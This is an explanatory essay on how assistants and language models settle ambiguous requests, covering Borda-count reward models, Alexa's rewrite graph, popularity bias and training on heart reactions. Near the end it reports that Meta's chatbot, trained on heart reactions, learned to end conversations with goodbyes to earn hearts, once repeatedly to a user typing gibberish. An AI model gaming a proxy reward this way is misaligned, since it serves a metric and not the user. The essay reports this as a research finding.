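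Restarting would probably not help with "one", because the error is in the labels. Taori and Hashimoto retrained their image models from scratch in every round, and the bias still grew. A more likely reason for the different results is how the models produced their outputs. Roe and colleagues sampled text from their models, which roughly preserves the share of each kind of answer. An assistant that always picks the most likely reading removes the less common ones at every step. Taori and Hashimoto saw this difference in language models they trained to complete sentences. The average number of quotation marks, a sign of repetitive writing, rose from 2.5 to 5.7 over 13 rounds when the models searched for the most probable text, but only from 0.4 to 0.6 when they sampled.

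### Hidden context and the Borda count

Chatbot developers often use a different kind of feedback, in which a person sees two answers and picks the better one. A reward model learns from many such choices to score any answer, and the developers then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, asked what the scores mean if people disagree because of what they call hidden context, which is information that affects people's feedback but is not an input to the reward model. Examples include who the person is and what standard they applied, such as whether they were looking for the more helpful answer or the less harmful one.

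They proved that the usual training method ranks answers by their Borda count, after a voting rule named for the 18th-century Frenchman Jean-Charles de Borda. The Borda count of an option is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to another option, averaged over all the other options. (Their definition also counts each option as tied with itself, which changes the numbers but not the order.)

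This can differ from the majority's choice. One of their proofs contains an abstract example that fits music well. Suppose an assistant can respond to a request by playing the song "One", a mix of Metallica songs, or a general rock station, and users rank the three as follows.

| Share of users | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | "One" | Metallica mix | rock station |
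| 30% | Metallica mix | rock station | "One" |
| 10% | rock station | Metallica mix | "One" |

Most users rank "One" first, and it beats both the mix and the station by 60% to 40%, so its Borda count (its average share of the vote across the two comparisons) is 60%. The mix gets 40% against "One" and 90% against the station, so its Borda count is 65%. The station's is 25%. A reward model trained on these comparisons gives the highest score to the mix, which hardly anyone dislikes.

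Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof of the general result. The model predicts the chance that a person prefers answer *a* to answer *b* from the difference between their scores:

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

When the loss is lowest, each answer's average predicted chance of winning equals its actual average, which is its Borda count. An answer's predicted average rises with its score, so the answer with the higher Borda count has the higher score.

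The proof assumes that developers know how people would judge every pair of answers, and that the model can score each answer independently. Real reward models are trained on few of the possible pairs and use the same parameters for all their scores. Halpern and colleagues describe cases in which such a model scores an answer below one that everybody likes less. If developers first reduce each pair to the majority's verdict, training instead follows the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many head-to-head contests they win. "One" beats both of its rivals, so it would come first under this rule, whereas it came second under the Borda count. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this known weakness, that an option can beat every rival and still not come first, among the failures that preference training inherits from the Borda rule.

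Apple's labelling network learned from labels, not comparisons, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. Such a network estimates how common each label is, and the system takes the most common one. With only two readings, the Borda rule and the majority agree, because a reading's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it. With three or more, a model trained on labels picks the largest group's choice, even if that group is a minority. Suppose 40% of the people who ask for "Hello" want Adele's song, 35% want Lionel Richie's and 25% want somebody else's. A model that learns only these shares picks Adele's and gets 60% of requests wrong.

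The idea of hidden context does carry over, and with it a limit on what the data can reveal. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe an imaginary chatbot that advises high school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States pay for college. A minority need this information badly. Comparisons record which answer people prefer but not how strongly, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out.

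More data of the same kind would not solve this. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always work out from comparisons alone which answer has the higher average benefit. Suppose half of the users gain 3 points from an answer and the other half lose 1, for an average gain of 1 point. If the first half gained 1 point and the others lost 3, the average would be a loss of 1 point. The comparisons would be split evenly in both cases. Labels from listening behaviour have the same limitation, because they may show that someone wanted another song but not whether that person was mildly bored or thoroughly annoyed.

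A model's output can at least show that people disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. They then calculated the share of the variation in scores that the answers explained. For one version of the method, this share was 0.89 when people had judged helpfulness and 0.77 when they had judged harmlessness, but only 0.53 when the data mixed the two without saying which was which. A labelling network gives a simpler warning when it assigns the title a probability of 0.8 instead of 0.99, but the warning is lost if the rest of the assistant receives only the winning label.

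### The case for the majority reading

Choosing the majority reading is still the best policy for an assistant that knows nothing about the speaker and wants to make as few errors as possible. Suppose that 80% of requests mean the song and that the assistant chooses this reading with probability *t*. The expected error rate is

$$0.8(1-t) + 0.2t = 0.8 - 0.6t$$

This falls steadily as *t* rises, so the assistant makes the fewest errors by choosing the song every time. Here is how that compares with choosing at random, either in proportion to the shares or with equal chances.

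| How the assistant chooses | All requests misread | Song requests misread | Any-song requests misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| always the song | 20% | 0% | 100% |
| the song 80% of the time | 32% | 20% | 80% |
| the song half of the time | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Choosing in proportion keeps the minority visible in the data, which is why Taori and Hashimoto found sampling more stable. But it makes 12 more errors in every 100 requests, and the assistant still misreads people who want any song four times out of five. It also makes the assistant unpredictable. If "Play one by Metallica" always produced the song "One", someone who wanted any song could learn to say "Play any song by Metallica" instead.

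The last row of the table is what an assistant would do if it tried to keep the error rate of the worst-off group as low as possible. Hashimoto and colleagues recommend training with a similar aim. Their method gives more weight to examples on which the model does badly, and does not need to know who belongs to which group. They tested it on software that suggests the next word as people type, using tweets in African-American English and in standard American English. People who typed the African-American English tweets rated the new system 4.0 out of 5, compared with 3.7 for ordinary training, and the share who would continue using it rose from 70% to 85%. Satisfaction among the others fell only slightly. (The researchers simulated the long-term effects from these answers, because running the system for real would have cost too much.)

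That result depended on the two groups writing differently, which let one system serve both. When two groups use the same words but want different things, the assistant can only get more of the smaller group's requests right by getting more of the larger group's wrong. With an 80/20 split, moving from the first row of the table to the last means misreading an extra 40 song requests to get 10 any-song requests right. That trade would be hard to defend to users unless the 10 mattered far more.

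The argument for the majority reading assumes that both kinds of error are equally bad. For "Play one by Metallica" they are not, which strengthens the case for playing "One", because anyone who wanted any Metallica song still gets one. Suppose hearing another track counts as a full error for a listener who wanted "One", and hearing "One" counts as a tenth of an error for a listener who wanted any song. Even if only 40% want "One", playing it causes an average of 0.06 errors per request, compared with 0.4 for playing something else. "One" can therefore be the right first guess even when most people meant something else. A tenth of an error is probably too low for a listener who is hearing "One" for the tenth time in a month.

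The argument also depends on estimating the shares correctly, and self-confirming labels can make a 40% share look like 100%. Finally, it applies only when the assistant knows nothing about the speaker, which is rarely true of a device someone uses every day. If a user has stopped "One" three times this week and picked another Metallica song each time, the 80% figure for all users is no longer the best estimate of what that user means.

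## How some users' corrections are applied to all users

When a user stops a song and asks again in different words, the second request is good evidence of what the first one meant. Engineers at Amazon collected these second requests, called rephrases, from millions of Alexa customers and used them for query rewriting, in which the assistant rewords a request before interpreting it. The system learned the new wordings from customers who had corrected Alexa, then applied them to everyone who used the same original words.

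*Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues, 2020) describes the first version, which belongs to an earlier Alexa. Hively (2026) reports in *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about* that Amazon had made the newer Alexa+ free to all Prime members by October 2026.

### From sessions to a graph

The researchers divided three months of anonymised logs into sessions, each a series of requests from one customer to one device with at most 45 seconds between consecutive requests. A session counted as a failure if the user ended it by interrupting Alexa, for instance with "stop", or gave up after Alexa couldn't handle the request. Every other session counted as a success, so a user who put up with the wrong song counted as satisfied, as with Apple's 30-second rule.

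People ask for the same thing in many ways, so the researchers replaced each request with Alexa's own interpretation of it, which consists of a domain, an intent and the labelled entities. "Play Despicable Me" and "put on Despicable Me" then become the same interpretation. About a million interpretations remained, and each became a point in a graph. An arrow runs from one interpretation to another if the second ever came right after the first, and its weight is the probability of that step:

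$$P(j \mid i) = \frac{\text{number of times } j \text{ came right after } i}{\text{number of times } i \text{ occurred}}$$

Two more points stand for success and failure, which makes the graph an absorbing Markov chain. In such a chain, the next step depends only on the current point, and every point can lead to an end point, which the chain never leaves. Amazon Science's *How we taught Alexa to correct her own defects* compares the graph to the board game Chutes and Ladders, where the die gives fixed odds of moving from each square to certain others until the game ends.

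### Choosing a rewrite

The researchers illustrate the method with three sessions in which users wanted the album *Despicable Me*, but Alexa misheard the title as "stickable me". *A Self-Learning Framework for Large-Scale Conversational AI Systems*, a later overview of Alexa's methods by Liu, Guo and colleagues, gives the wording of each request. The letters in this table stand for Alexa's interpretations.

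| Session | Requests as Alexa heard them | Interpretations | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "play stickable me", "can you play stickable me" | A, A | failure |
| 2 | "put on stickable me", "play songs from stickable me", "play despicable me" | A, B, D | success |
| 3 | "play stickable me", "play the album stickable me", "play despicable me" | A, C, D | success |

Interpretation A occurs four times. A again, B, C and failure each follow it once, so each of these steps has a probability of 1/4. B and C always lead to D, and D always leads to success.

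Let *x* be the probability that a session now at A will end in success at D. One time in four, the session stays at A and faces the same odds again. Two times in four, it moves to B or C and from there to D. The rest of the time it fails. Therefore

$$x = \tfrac{1}{4}x + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{4}, \qquad x = \tfrac{2}{3}$$

Request A never led directly to success, so leaving it unchanged scores 0. The system instead rewrites A as D, which scores 2/3. It also rewrites B and C as D, and leaves D unchanged.

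The general formula does the same for any number of interpretations. Let *Q* be the matrix of step probabilities between interpretations, without the two end points. *Q*² then contains the probabilities of getting from one interpretation to another in exactly two steps, *Q*³ in three steps, and so on. The sum of all these is

$$N = I + Q + Q^2 + Q^3 + \dots = (I - Q)^{-1}$$

where *I* is the identity matrix, which stands for taking no step at all. Each entry of *N* is the expected number of visits to interpretation *t* by a session that starts at *s*. The score of *t* as a rewrite for *s* is

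$$\text{score}(s \to t) = N_{s,t} \cdot P(\text{success} \mid t)$$

In the example, a session that starts at A visits A an expected 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3 times. Each visit leads to D through B or C with probability 1/2, so the entry for A and D is 4/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, as before. The researchers could not easily invert a matrix with a million rows, so they approximated the result by following paths of up to five steps. Most sessions were no longer than that.

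The score is the probability that a session starting at *s* will end successfully with *t* as its last interpretation. The system therefore chooses the most common successful ending. If people use the same words but succeed with different interpretations, the system applies the interpretation from the largest group of successful sessions to everyone who uses those words.

Users who try again may not represent most users. Suppose 60 of every 100 people who use a wording want one song and 40 want another, and Alexa plays neither. If only 10 of the 60 try again but 30 of the 40 do, the second song scores 0.3 and the first only 0.1. People who give up leave no record of what they wanted, so the rewrite reflects the wishes of those who persist. Frequent users also have more influence, because every interaction is weighted equally. Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues (2021) report this weighting in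 the journal version, *Feedback-based self-learning in large-scale conversational AI agents*, although they required a minimum number of customers behind each estimate.

The chain can also join corrections from people who wanted different things, because it ignores how a session reached the current request. Suppose some users who can't get a particular album fall back on "play Lil Wayne", and most other people who say "play Lil Wayne" go on to ask for his song "Lollipop". The model then estimates a fair chance that a request for the album will lead to "Lollipop", even if no single user ever went from one to the other. For the same reason, the system can find good corrections that no single session contains.

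### One table for every user

After choosing an interpretation, the system has to turn it back into words, because Alexa's language-understanding component takes a sentence as input. It combines each interpretation's score with how often each wording had produced that interpretation, and picks the best wording overall. It then stores the original request and its replacement as a pair in a table, such as "play babe shark" and "play baby shark". Alexa looks up each new request in the table and, if it finds an entry, passes on the replacement instead. The researchers updated the table every day.

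The lookup used only the text of the request. Ponnusamy and colleagues describe the system as "fundamentally stateless across users", meaning it kept no information about individuals while it ran. Every user whose request matched an entry therefore got the same rewrite. This design kept the system fast and easy to run for millions of people.

Alexa also made the change without asking. The researchers regarded a request for confirmation as "an added friction" and tried to avoid it as much as possible. That is reasonable for "maj and dragons", which matches no artist. It is riskier when the original wording also makes sense, because the user doesn't know that Alexa has replaced it. Someone who hears the wrong song may assume that Alexa misheard and repeat the same words more clearly, which only retrieves the same rewrite. (Alexa later asked some users "Did you mean …?" before acting on a rewrite.)

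A more specific request can avoid the problem. *Search based Self-Learning Query Rewrite System in Conversational AI* (Fan, Cho and colleagues, 2021) points out that an entry in the table applies only when a request matches it exactly. Adding an artist's name therefore usually prevents the rewrite. But some entries remove such details. One turned "play walk hard by dewey cox" into "play walk hard".

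### Better on average

Annotators checked 5,679 pairs of original requests and the graph's rewrites, and judged 93.4% of the rewrites accurate. A neural network that the researchers trained on rephrases reached 55.2% on the same requests. According to the researchers, the graph did better because it used all three months of data instead of rephrases alone, took into account how often users moved from one request to another, and grouped requests by interpretation. Unlike the graph, the network also could not recognise when a request needed no rewrite.

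The researchers then compared rewriting with no rewriting for over two weeks of live use. Rewriting reduced the defect rate, the share of interactions that a trained model judged to have left the user dissatisfied, by more than 30%. Three months after the launch, the researchers counted 11.8 helpful rewrites for every harmful one, close to the annotators' ratio of 12. Rewriting later became a routine part of Alexa. Liu and colleagues studied a larger system that combined several rewriting methods. Over six weeks, it changed 5.2% to 5.3% of all requests and reduced defects by about 18%.

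These results are good, and many of the rewrites are hard to object to. Someone who says "play shadow by lady gaga" almost certainly wants "Shallow". But the ratio of 11.8 is based on the number of rewrites, not the number of people they helped. A rewrite counted as helpful if it had a significantly lower defect rate than the original request, and that average can fall even when some users get worse results.

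Liu and colleagues describe a user who says "play Fearless" and gets a Pink Floyd song, stops it, gets the same song again, and then asks for "Fearless" by Taylor Swift. Suppose 70 of every 100 people who say "play Fearless" want the Taylor Swift song and 30 want Pink Floyd's. Suppose 50 of those 70 rephrase successfully and 20 give up. The Taylor Swift rewrite then scores 0.5 and the original 0.3, so the system adopts the rewrite.

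| | Alexa plays Pink Floyd | Alexa rewrites to Taylor Swift |
|---|---|---|
| Defects among the 70 Taylor Swift listeners | 70 | 0 |
| Defects among the 30 Pink Floyd listeners | 0 | 30 |
| Defects per 100 requests | 70 | 30 |

Defects fall by 57%, and this counts as one helpful rewrite. But the request, which always worked for the Pink Floyd listeners, now fails every time they make it.

In one published example, Alexa changed "play a. b. c." to "play the alphabet song", which annotators labelled a good rewrite. Ponnusamy and colleagues report a predicted defect rate of 78.5% for the original request and 34.1% for the rewrite. Alexa was clearly right to prefer the alphabet song, but some users whose rewritten requests still went badly may have wanted "ABC" by the Jackson 5. It's unclear from these figures how many did, because people also stop songs for other reasons.

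Annotators are unlikely to catch such cases, as in Apple's test. Liu and colleagues note that an annotator who sees "Fearless" without knowing the user's preferences may have to guess what the user meant based on overall popularity.

The researchers acknowledged in 2021 that the method may improve things for most users but worsen them for people outside "the majority preference pool". They gave this as one reason for adding another check on rewrites, but that check compares average defect rates. In the "Fearless" example, it would compare 70% with 30% and approve the rewrite.

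### Carter Five and Carter Four

Ponnusamy and colleagues also published some of the system's mistakes. In one, it rewrote "play carter five by lil wayne" as "play carter four by lil wayne". *Tha Carter V* and *Tha Carter IV* are different albums by the American rapper, and users are unlikely to have confused the numbers. The researchers attribute the mistake to the logs, which covered a period when requests for the fifth album usually failed, so users asked for something similar instead.

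The graph treats such a substitute as a correction. Suppose 100 people ask for "Carter Five" and Alexa can't play it for any of them. If 30 then ask for "Carter Four" and let it play, while the other 70 give up, "Carter Four" scores 0.3 and the original scores 0. The system adopts the rewrite, although all 100 people wanted "Carter Five" and only 30 accepted the substitute. A rewrite only has to score higher than the original request and the other candidates, however low those scores are.

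Learning from users' corrections can also lead an assistant to favor popular results. Amazon Science describes customers whose requests for a song fail and who often settle for the same chart-topping song instead. Because their sessions succeed when that song plays, the system may learn to play it for all of those requests, even though the customers may have wanted many different songs.

In a related error, the system replaced specific requests with general ones. It changed "play swaggy playlist" to "shuffle my songs", because users whose first request failed had tried many different things and often ended with something generic. The researchers thought rules or a further ranking model could fix this. They found mistaken changes of song or artist harder to detect, because users often need such a change.

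To remove bad rewrites, the researchers compared the defect rate of each rewrite with that of the original request. They blocked a rewrite only if it was significantly worse at the 1% level, so rewrites stayed when the evidence was unclear. For example, if the original failed 15 times out of 50 and the rewrite failed 22 times out of 50, the rewrite would stay, because the difference could easily arise by chance. For rare requests, there may never be enough evidence to block a bad rewrite.

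By 2021, the researchers had added a model that estimated defect rates from similar requests, and they ran the check every four hours. The check could restore "Carter Five" once the album became available and requests for it began to succeed. From a sample of 921 rewrites, Ponnusamy and colleagues estimated that 6.4% of distinct rewrites were bad and that the check removed only about 12.9% of those. About a quarter of the rewrites it removed were not bad. The researchers expected better figures if they weighted rewrites by use, since common requests provide more evidence.

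### When rewrites distort their own evidence

The first model learned from logs of what users said and how Alexa responded. Once Alexa began rewriting requests, its responses depended on the rewrites as well as the user's words. In *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI*, Ponnusamy, Mathialagan and colleagues (2022) describe two ways this distorts what a model learns when it keeps retraining on new logs.

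In their first example, Alexa often mishears "play team" as "play theme". Users rephrase, and the system learns to rewrite "play theme" as "play team by lorde". Suppose this satisfies 90% of users. If the log records only the original request and the outcome, "play theme" appears to succeed 90% of the time, so the next model drops the rewrite as unnecessary. Users hear the wrong thing again and rephrase, a later model relearns the rewrite, and the cycle repeats. Someone who wants a track called "Theme" would get it only while the rewrite is absent.

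An obvious fix is to record the rewrite as if the user had said it. The log would then contain "play theme", followed by "play team by lorde" and a success, so the right wording would get the credit. But when the rewrite is bad, this makes the original request look like the mistake. In the second example, "play la da dee" works well until Alexa starts to rewrite it as "play lady". The log then contains "play la da dee" followed by "play lady" every time, as if users had been dissatisfied with the first request and tried again.

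Suppose an assistant rewrites "play la da dee" as "play lady". Of 100 people who make the original request, 35 let "Lady" play, 25 ask again for "la da dee by cody simpson", and 40 give up. The original request scores 0 because the log contains no case where it led directly to success. "Play lady" scores 0.35 and the request for the correct song scores 0.25, so the system keeps the bad rewrite. It would do so even if the original request had satisfied 95 of 100 people before the rewrite began. The researchers warn that a model trained this way may recover slowly or not at all.

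In both Alexa examples, the error comes from assigning an outcome to the wrong wording, which can make a faulty request look like a working one, or the reverse. This differs from the self-confirming labels that can arise when a model learns from the songs it chose to play.

The proposed correction combines the two ways of recording a rewrite and decides how much to trust each one. It looks at three points: the original request, the rewrite, and whatever came next. One path goes from the original to the rewrite and then to what came next, and another skips the rewrite. Three weights control these paths:

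$$\alpha = P(p_W > p_X), \qquad \beta = \alpha^{\rho}, \qquad \gamma = 1 - \alpha\beta$$

Here p_X is the success rate without rewriting and p_W is the rate with it. The weight α on the step from the original to the rewrite is the estimated probability that rewriting works better. A beta distribution represents the uncertainty about each success rate, so a small difference in a small sample gives a moderate α. If the original succeeded in two of four cases and the rewrite in three of four, α is about 0.74 (assuming that all success rates were equally likely beforehand).

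The weight β applies to the step from the rewrite to the user's next request. It depends on ρ, which measures how similar the two are in spelling and sound, from 0 to 1. A high ρ reduces β, because Alexa has probably misunderstood a user who follows a rewrite with a similar-sounding request. The last weight, γ, applies to the direct step that skips the rewrite.

For the "Lady" rewrite, α might be 0.1 and ρ might be 0.8. Then β is about 0.16 and γ about 0.98, so the model treats the session almost as if the rewrite had never happened. For a good rewrite with an α of 0.95 and a ρ of 0.2, β is about 0.99 and γ about 0.06, so the model keeps the rewrite in the path and gives it the credit.

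The new model was much better at choosing rewrites. Its area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how well a model finds good rewrites without also accepting bad ones, was 27.45% larger than that of the old model with the same additional training data. As the researchers retrained both models on new feedback over time, the new model became more accurate and the old one became less accurate.

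They then tested the new model with customers for nearly six weeks, in 11 regional versions of Alexa and six languages. Compared with the old model, it reduced defects by 25.78% in English, and by between 22.73% (German) and 31.22% (French) across all six languages. In one English example, the old model rewrote "play tokyo take out" as "play tokyo takedown", while the new one found "Towkyo Takeout" by the composer Michael Giacchino.

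Another way to get reliable evidence is to leave some requests unchanged. In the later experiments that Liu and colleagues describe, Alexa withheld 2% of the rewrites it would otherwise have made, so the researchers could compare the results of the original wording directly with those of the rewrites. This works much better for common requests than for rare ones, because if people use a wording only 100 times, the comparison rests on about two requests.

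### Adapting to the majority

The 2022 system adapts faster when preferences change across many customers. This is useful for music, where a new hit can quickly change what most people mean by a title. Even so, Ponnusamy and colleagues warn that a widely used rewrite with a long record of success could suddenly go wrong, and that the model might then need about as much negative feedback to outweigh that record. They suggest giving recent evidence more weight. In the meantime, they relied on separate checks that update more often.

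Individual preferences have a limited role. The model calculates α from the individual customer's evidence if there is enough, and otherwise from all customers' evidence. If that is also too little, it uses the kind of change the rewrite makes, such as adding an artist. The threshold is low. By the standard formula for the intervals the paper uses, five uses of each wording are always enough. But α only determines how the model interprets past sessions, and the paper does not describe a separate set of rewrites for each customer.

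The researchers concede that when people want many different things, or only a few people use a wording, what the model learns depends on "the more prevalent cohort". They considered this a minor problem in practice because other parts of Alexa, including rewriting based on one user's own history, could act instead. That is a fair defence of Alexa as a whole if those parts have enough information about the user. The shared model does little for the 30 Pink Floyd listeners, because rewriting "Fearless" still works better on average, so α stays close to 1 and the model keeps the rewrite. If most people later want a new song with the same title, the model can learn to play that one, which is still not the song the Pink Floyd listeners want.

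## Why language models favour the better-known meaning

The assistants described so far learned what people mean from records of earlier requests. A large language model favours some meanings before it has any users, because it learns from text in which some things appear far more often than others. Developers may then train it further on how users react to its answers, so that it gives more of the kinds of answer they like. Popularity in text and popularity with users can favour different readings of the same request, and neither depends on who is asking.

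### Names with a famous owner

Researchers were measuring the advantage of better-known entities before chatbots became common. *Robustness Evaluation of Entity Disambiguation Using Prior Probes* (Provatorova, Vakulenko et al., 2021) introduced ShadowLink, a test built from names that several Wikipedia pages share. The paper says that one entity overshadows another if they share a name and the first is more common. For example, Michael Jordan the basketball player overshadows Michael Jordan the scientist.

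For each of 904 names, the test contains a passage about the most common entity with that name and another about a less common one. The researchers measured how common an entity is by counting the links to its Wikipedia page from other Wikipedia pages. They took the passages from other websites and shortened each name to the form the entities share, such as "Smith" for "John Smith", so that only the surrounding words showed which entity the passage was about.

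Researchers tested eight systems that match names in a text to entries in a knowledge base, and scored them from 0 to 1 with a measure that penalises both wrong and missed matches. No system scored above 0.35 on entities overshadowed by a more famous namesake, while the best score on the famous namesakes was 0.57. Two human annotators averaged about 0.95 on both kinds, excluding passages that either found ambiguous.

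The best system scored 0.93 on little-known entities whose names were mostly unambiguous, so rarity alone did not cause the problem. An obscure band with a unique name may therefore be easier to find than a fairly successful one that shares its name with a star.

The researchers also put each name into sentences that gave no clue to its meaning, to find each system's default answer. One system, REL, wrongly gave its default answer in about half of the passages about overshadowed entities. GENRE, another of the eight systems, also tended to favour popular entities in historical documents about music, according to *Musical Heritage Historical Entity Linking* (2025).

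Newer models make much better use of context. In *Select, Don't Train*, Polat, Daza and colleagues (2026) used a search system to find up to 16 candidates for each name, then had a language model choose among their descriptions. With GPT-5.4-mini, scores on ShadowLink depended heavily on the search.

| Search system | Overshadowed entities | Famous namesakes |
|---|---|---|
| trained search model | 83.8 | 84.8 |
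| keyword search of a prepared list | 74.8 | 86.8 |
| Wikipedia's own search | 59.7 | 79.6 |

When the correct entity was among the candidates, the language model chose it roughly 95% of the time if it was famous and 88% if it was overshadowed. The first row doesn't show this gap because the trained search model happened to find the overshadowed entities more often than the famous ones (95.4% of the time, compared with 89.6%). Wikipedia's search missed the overshadowed entity in 17.5% of cases, so the language model could not have chosen it then.

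Some errors remained even when the search succeeded and the context was clear. In news reports about football matches, GPT-5.4-mini repeatedly linked "England" to the country, although the national football team was on the list. ShadowLink's passages average nearly 30 words, compared with about five for the voice requests in Apple's research, so a model that handles the passages well may still choose the famous meaning when someone says only a few words.

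### Boeing's date of birth

A system may fail on ShadowLink because it has too little information about the less common entity. In *To Know or Not To Know?*, Sedova, Litschko and colleagues (2024) ruled out this explanation in their own study by first checking that their six language models could describe both meanings of all 49 names they used. Each name, such as Apple, Jaguar, Amazon or Boeing, refers to both a company and something else.

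To find each model's preferred reading, researchers asked it to group a list of names by what they had in common, a task that did not favour either meaning. They then asked for a property that fits only one meaning, such as a founding year or a date of birth. They graded whether the model answered about the right kind of thing, not whether its facts were correct.

On average, the models chose the right reading 85.4% of the time when it was their preferred reading and 74.5% of the time when it wasn't. Naming the type, as in "company Apple", raised these figures to 99.0% and 85.1% but did not close the gap.

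The models tended to prefer the reading with the more popular Wikipedia page. The page for Boeing the company is nearly 1.5 times as popular as the page for its founder, William Boeing, and no model gave a person's date of birth when asked for "the date of birth for Boeing". The models usually answered correctly for Disney and Tesla, where the person is more popular than the company. All six models date from 2024 or earlier, so current models probably make fewer of these mistakes.

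Wikipedia page views are only a rough guide to what a model was trained on. Most companies keep their training text private, but the text used to train the OLMo models is public. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) counted how often 2,000 entities (people, places, organisations, artworks and products) appeared across all 7.4 trillion tokens of that text. They then repeatedly asked the models which of two entities was more popular and used the answers to rank the entities.

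The larger model's ranking had a correlation of 0.795 with the counts, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The correlation was 0.755 for Wikipedia page views and 0.737 for the smaller model's ranking.

These correlations are high partly because the researchers chose the 200 most frequent and 200 least frequent entities of each type from a larger sample. Among the frequent entities alone, the larger model's correlation was 0.509, and among the rare ones it was 0.308. Page views barely correlated with the counts for rare entities (0.101), so the training text seems to explain better how the model ranks obscure things. The study can't prove that the text caused the rankings, because the researchers didn't change the text and measure the effect. It also left out names that commonly refer to several things, so it explains which entities a model treats as famous, but not how often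 the model chooses the more famous one when two share a name.

### Famous wrong answers

Models can also choose a false answer because it is famous. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 22 open models several versions of the same multiple-choice questions. They kept each question's correct answer but varied how famous the wrong options were, measured by Wikipedia page views. On one question, DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose Marguerite of Valois over the correct answer, the less famous Marie de' Medici.

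On one set of questions, DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose from the more famous half of the options 66% of the time when every wrong option was more famous than the right one, compared with 49.9% when the wrong options were chosen at random. The paper reports the 66% as how often models choose popular wrong answers, but it is the share of all choices that fell in the more famous half. The model made about as many mistakes in both versions, with accuracy of 31.2% and 31.1%. When every wrong option is more famous than the right one, any mistake is a choice of something more famous than the truth.

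Two stronger models give clearer evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 67.3% of the questions right when the wrong options were less famous than the correct answer, and 58.7% when they were more famous. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 64.6% and 55.4%. Both versions used the same questions, so question difficulty can't explain the drop.

In another version of the quiz, the correct choice was "None of the above". Models picked it only 11% of the time, and the most famous option 34% of the time. This may be relevant to "Play one by Metallica", which can mean any song by the band, with the song title left empty. If models favour a famous name over an empty slot, they will tend to fill in "One". However, the study did not test music requests, which are quite different from a four-option quiz.

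Abdallah and colleagues also devised a correction that lowers the probability of famous options. On questions where every wrong option was more famous than the right one, it raised accuracy by an average of 27.6 percentage points across eight models. But setting the strength of the correction requires questions with known answers. An ambiguous request has no single correct answer, and lowering the probability of the famous meaning would often penalise the one most users want.

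### When every reading is valid

In the tests with names and quiz questions, the model had enough information to find the right answer. Only a person has a date of birth, so a model asked for one is wrong to answer about a company, whoever is asking. But "Play one by Metallica" can mean the song "One" or any song by the band, so choosing the better-known meaning is a mistake only if the user meant the other.

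In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested models on 1,142 ambiguous questions. They created a separate conversation for each possible reading, 3,649 in all, with a simulated user who wanted that reading and corrected the model if it assumed another. GPT-5.4 made an average of 0.81 wrong assumptions per conversation and Claude Opus 4.6 made 0.88, because both usually answered without asking what the user meant.

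GPT-5.4 completed 31.8% of the conversations without a wrong assumption or a needless question, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30.5%. A model that gave every user the same valid reading of a question would be right the first time in 1,142 of the 3,649 conversations (31.3%). Both models therefore scored about as well as they would if they did this.

Models repeatedly fell into what Dutta and colleagues call the "default entity trap", in which a model assumes the globally dominant meaning, such as the American version of something instead of the British one, or a film instead of a radio programme. The test gives rare readings as much weight as common ones, so the same models would misread a smaller share of requests in real use, where most people want the common reading.

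### Training on heart reactions

Developers can use feedback from users to change the preferences a model learns from text. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* how Meta trained a chatbot on "love" reactions, the heart emoji that people can attach to a message. About 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received one.

The researchers collected a million examples and included enough hearts to make up 10% of them. They used these to train a reward model, which scores an answer by estimating

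$$P(\text{heart} \mid \text{conversation},\ \text{latest message},\ \text{answer})$$

The only information the reward model receives about the user is what they wrote in up to ten earlier turns of the conversation. This is again pooled training, but the scores estimate how often people react with a heart, not the Borda count from comparing pairs of answers.

A reward of this kind can favour the minority reading if the people who mean it give hearts more often. Suppose 70 of every 100 people who send an ambiguous message mean one thing and 30 mean another, and that people react only to answers that fit what they meant. If the larger group gives a heart to one fitting answer in 1,000 and the smaller group to five in 1,000, answers to the majority reading get a heart 0.07% of the time and answers to the minority reading 0.15% of the time. Hearts were in fact concentrated in certain kinds of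 conversation, such as companionship, recommendations and personal writing.

The researchers had the chatbot write four answers to each prompt, scored them, and trained it towards the best one, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. They combined the heart reward with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. Then they tested three versions on live users, with at least a million prompts each.

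| Weight of the heart reward | Heart reactions | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | up 9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | up 28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is reliable, but it amounts to roughly 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. The reward model's average scores also predicted changes in live users' heart reactions well, with a correlation of 0.95 across ten earlier versions of the chatbot.

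As a side effect, the chatbot tried to end conversations. People often react with a heart when they say goodbye, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one, and training made such messages more common. In one example, the higher-scoring reply to a greeting was that it had been nice chatting. The version with the largest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who typed gibberish.

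The answers changed mostly in tone, becoming more cheerful, and the reward model was poor at distinguishing true statements from false ones. Han and colleagues did not test ambiguous requests, so their results don't show that heart reactions push a chatbot towards the more popular reading.

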